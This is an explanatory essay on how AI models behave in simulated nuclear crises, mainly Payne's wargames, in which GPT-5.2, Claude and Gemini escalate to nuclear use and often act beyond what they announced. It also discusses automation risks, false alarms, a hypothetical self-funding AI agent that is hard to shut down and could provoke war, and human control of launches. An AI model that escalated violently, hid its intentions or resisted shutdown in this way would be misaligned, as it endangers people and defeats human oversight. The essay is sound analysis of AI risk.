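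Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran the best-known simulations, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists. Axios reports that American forces used Claude during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI has agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems.

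### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

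On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described only in words. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear, ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and population. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps higher, and the opponent couldn't tell this was an accident.

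No model chose a concession. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting positions, and they did this in about 7% of choices. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but 60% to 70% of its more serious moves went further than it had announced.

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, and after only 14% to 18% of moves at or above a limited nuclear strike, depending on which of the paper's counts is used. Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives the 25% figure for actual nuclear use, but in the paper it also covers threats.

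### Nuclear use or nuclear signalling?

News reports differ on what happened in 95% of the games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers in its headline to signalling, meaning threats and alerts, but quotes Payne as referring to tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller battlefield weapons.

In Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side made a move counted as tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21. The second category includes a limited nuclear strike and every step above it. Two of those higher steps are only threats to destroy cities, so a game could count as nuclear use without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

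Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those occurred in three separate games and nobody used one later, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The 95% figure for use may therefore be somewhat too high, but most games did involve nuclear strikes.

| Model | Games with a limited nuclear strike or any higher step | Games with a threat to destroy cities or any higher step | Games with full nuclear war |
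|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game where it had been told in the instructions that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower step, and each time an accident turned it into full nuclear war.

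### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games against other models without a deadline and only two of six with one.

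The deadline games also had more frightening stories. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, defeat would destroy the player's government and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

The rules gave models another reason to strike late. A deadline game ended on a fixed turn, and the side with more territory won. A nuclear strike on the last turn could win the game because the victim had no turn left to retaliate. In the earlier deterrence formula, this reduced p, the chance that the defender carries out its threat, to zero. GPT-5.2 seems to have understood at least part of this. Before a last-turn strike that won it a game about mineral rights, it wrote that "there is no future turn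 to recover". Real crises also have deadlines, such as ultimatums, but the victim could still retaliate afterward with its submarines.

### Earlier tests and a contrary result

Payne's findings fit earlier ones. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in simulated conflicts whose starting scenarios included a neutral one and an invasion. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

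Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected the same result but did not find it at first. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes their simulation of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. In the first version, the two sides tested nuclear weapons as a show of force but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without the tests. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

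League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If they had run each three times, and every run had an even chance of turning nuclear, there would be about a 1 in 500 chance that no run of the first two versions turned nuclear and every run of the third did. Luck is a poor explanation if the results were that consistent. But their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players could write their own moves and, in the first two versions, set their own goals. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

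Other simulations also ended less violently than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that models usually kept nuclear use limited and that the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

A cautious AI can also make escalation more likely. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis with two American security councils, one run by people and the other by AI. The AI council's apparent wish to avoid confrontation made the team playing China more willing to put pressure on it. Both councils decided not to fight for two small islands near the Chinese coast, but the human council sent escorted ships through China's blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. Americans played the Chinese side, so the game is weak evidence of how Beijing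 would respond.

### Training text or the rules of the game?

Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and most of what they say there never enters the training text.

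This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in League and Dawson's game were presumably trained on much the same books and still found ways out. League and Dawson suspect that the goal matters more. A 2021 study, done before language models were common in wargames, found that games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. This gives some support to the idea that a game's format can cause escalation, whoever is playing.

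Both explanations could be right. A model may learn from its training text that a nuclear strike is a normal way to win a crisis, and an instruction to win may then lead it to choose one.

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Researchers would run four versions of the game, varying whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu, and whether the game or the player sets the goal. With 100 runs of each, the researchers would have about a 90% chance of detecting a fall in nuclear use from 95% to 80% between two versions of the game.

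Their experiment would test whether the game's rules explain the escalation, but not whether the training text does, because it uses a single model with a single training history. Researchers could test both explanations, which predict different results, by also giving a copy of the model further training on how wars end and putting human experts in the same game.

| Change | If training text causes escalation | If goals and rules cause it |
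|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction to win | Stays high | Falls |
| Stop rewarding the more violent move | Stays high | Falls |
| Train a copy of the model on how wars end | Falls | Barely changes |
| Have human experts play | Humans escalate less than models | Humans escalate about as much |

Even a clear result might not apply to a new crisis. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game. The models seem to have been repeating history instead of reasoning from the state of the game.

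### Winning a crisis and avoiding a war

In Payne's game, the side that made the more violent move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, with some exceptions for empty threats. A lead of five points won the game outright. A player that conceded therefore usually lost territory, which makes it less surprising that none did. Fighting also wore down both armies, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn.

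GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 turns. Neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and one side lost a little territory. Payne calls the model's behaviour in games without deadlines "pathologically passive". He treats this game as a stalemate caused by passivity, but most people would call it a success if two real governments ended a nuclear crisis this way.

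A tournament that counts only wins can rank the worse adviser higher. Suppose one adviser wins 70% of crises but has a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war in each, while another wins 40% and has a 0.1% chance. The tournament would rank the first higher. But if a win is worth 10, a loss −10 and a nuclear war −10,000, the first averages about −96 per crisis and the second about −12.

A short tournament could also miss the danger. The first adviser would get through 21 crises without a nuclear war 81% of the time. As with weapons tests, a government would need 299 simulated crises, all without a nuclear war, to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% per crisis. Even then, it would know only how the adviser behaved in simulations.

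### How careful advice can still lead to war

Even with a perfectly cautious AI adviser, a leader may still have too little time. Because American and Russian forces can launch on warning, their leaders have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real, according to Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*. American law does not require the president to consult anyone. AI could also speed up conventional war, since planning tools already draft strikes in seconds. A government that expects to lose within hours may feel it has to decide early whether to use nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation* points out that leaders often need to slow a crisis down to let tempers cool. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy's advisers had time for 43 hours of recorded meetings.

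Leaders may also trust the machine too much. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* warns that people who work with decision aids tend to defer to them and may lose their own skills. It adds that decision-makers' biases tend to favour aggression, and that time pressure probably makes these biases worse.

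Trust in a warning system is dangerous in a crisis because leaders who already expect an attack have more reason to believe an alarm, even a false one. Suppose a system detects almost every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms will be real. But if leaders in a crisis believe the chance has risen to one in 1,000 per day, they should treat an alarm as about 91% likely to be real.

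If the true chance of an attack that day is only one in 100,000, the alarm is still about 91% likely to be false. An AI analyst that exaggerates the enemy's hostility could therefore make a false alarm convincing, even if the AI isn't connected to the warning system.

Slovic and Lin (2026) make a similar case about today's systems in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that AI can worsen people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation spirals and overload decision-makers with information. Too much information can be harmful even when nearly all of it is correct. If AI tools send a headquarters 500 assessments a day and 1% are wrong, the staff will have very little time to find the five wrong ones.

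#### Two automated systems

Two governments could also automate their responses to each other. Suppose country A's system answers every unit of B's mobilisation with 1.3 units of its own, and B's system answers every unit of A's with 0.9. Each full exchange multiplies the mobilisation by

1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17,

so ten exchanges make it almost five times as large. B could test its own system, find that it always responds with less than it faces, and conclude that it is safe. But whether the spiral grows depends on the product of the two numbers, and neither government knows the other's.

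Automation can make a crisis more dangerous just by speeding it up, even if neither side responds more forcefully. If a crisis escalates over ten exchanges, leaders have ten days to notice and stop it when each exchange takes a day, but only ten minutes when each takes a minute. Automated trading contributed to a stock-market crash in 2010 that temporarily wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes. Two nuclear powers at war would have no authority above them that could halt the fighting the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

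#### A third party

Strategists have long worried that a smaller country or a terrorist group might provoke a war between two nuclear powers. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that an AI agent could do it too. He means agents that earn money to pay for their own computing, which would make them hard to shut down. Such an agent wouldn't need access to nuclear systems or be trying to start a war. It might forge evidence or messages while pursuing some ordinary goal, and a frightened government might conclude that the agent belonged to its enemy.

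Panda presents this as a problem that could plausibly arise soon and deserves study. People can already do a simpler version, using AI to deceive a government. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms.

The Intercept published a report on 28 September 2026 under the headline *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The headline alone isn't enough to judge AI's role in any such incident. Investigators would need a record of what the system reported, who believed it and what stopped the escalation.

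### Threats that nobody can call off

A government might automate nuclear retaliation to make its threat more believable, because its leaders couldn't change their minds. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to deter a first strike. Political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied whether a state could instead use automation to support aggression.

Researchers surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. According to Fakti.bg's translation of their essay, participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some were told that people would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others that a computer would carry it out automatically. When the threat was automated, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia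 would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament were 9% more likely to support backing down.

The public result is much stronger evidence than the parliamentary one. If about 50 members of parliament saw each version of the story, and opinion was fairly evenly divided, chance would produce a gap of at least nine percentage points more than a third of the time. Among 1,000 members of the public, chance would almost never produce a gap of 13 points.

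In the deterrence formula, automation raises p without adding warheads. But the researchers told participants that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies, who might suspect a bluff. Showing them the software as proof could reveal how to disable it.

Automation also makes mistakes harder to stop. If a system had a 0.5% chance each day of launching by mistake during a crisis, the risk over 30 days would be about 14%. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders will avoid such a system for reasons like this. They worry more about states that fear an attack on their leadership or are losing a conventional war.

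### Could AI calm a crisis?

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives the case for using AI in early warning. An AI system can examine more data than people can and recognise patterns faster, which could leave leaders more time to decide. If missiles are 20 minutes away and analysts need eight minutes to assess the warning, a system that does it in two would increase the time left from 12 minutes to 18. The benefit depends on whether leaders use the extra six minutes to check the warning or to prepare a launch.

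AI could also reduce false alarms by comparing different sensors. Adding a second, equally good system would remove almost all false alarms if the two systems failed for unrelated reasons. On an ordinary day in the earlier example, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 1% to about 99%. But if both systems feed their data into the same AI model, one mistake in the model could produce two alarms that seem to confirm each other.

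Some of Payne's games show how an AI adviser might urge calm. In the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike, Claude wrote that its information had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions. A frightened president might benefit from hearing that advice. But Claude escalated later in the same game and won. In other games, models correctly described how the two sides' fears were feeding each other, then made the problem worse.

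The models also predicted their opponents' moves fairly well on average, but they were wrong when errors mattered most. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike, and then GPT-5.2 attacked. A leader whose AI adviser has been right on 50 quiet days is likely to trust it on the day of an attack, even if it is wrong that day.

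Armed forces could test AI advisers more directly by giving them to half the human teams in a war game and comparing how far each half escalates. They could adapt a game from November 2025, in which officers from NATO countries played an Arctic crisis against an AI-run Russian team, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026).

### Who decides to launch?

The United States promised in its 2022 defence strategy to keep a person "in the loop" for every decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them, as Dumbacher notes in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Presidents Biden and Xi later agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, treats that agreement as only a starting point.

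Neither of these political promises gives the other side a way to check that a government is keeping it. They also cover only the final decision. An AI system could still raise the alarm, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up the list of options, so a president with six minutes left would decide based almost entirely on a machine's work. Dumbacher therefore wants people to keep control of the warning systems as well, at least until engineers can stop AI models from inventing facts.

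That would mean giving officers the time and authority to disagree with the machine. Petrov doubted his computer because, as he later explained, five missiles seemed far too few for a real American attack, and he was confident enough to act on that doubt.
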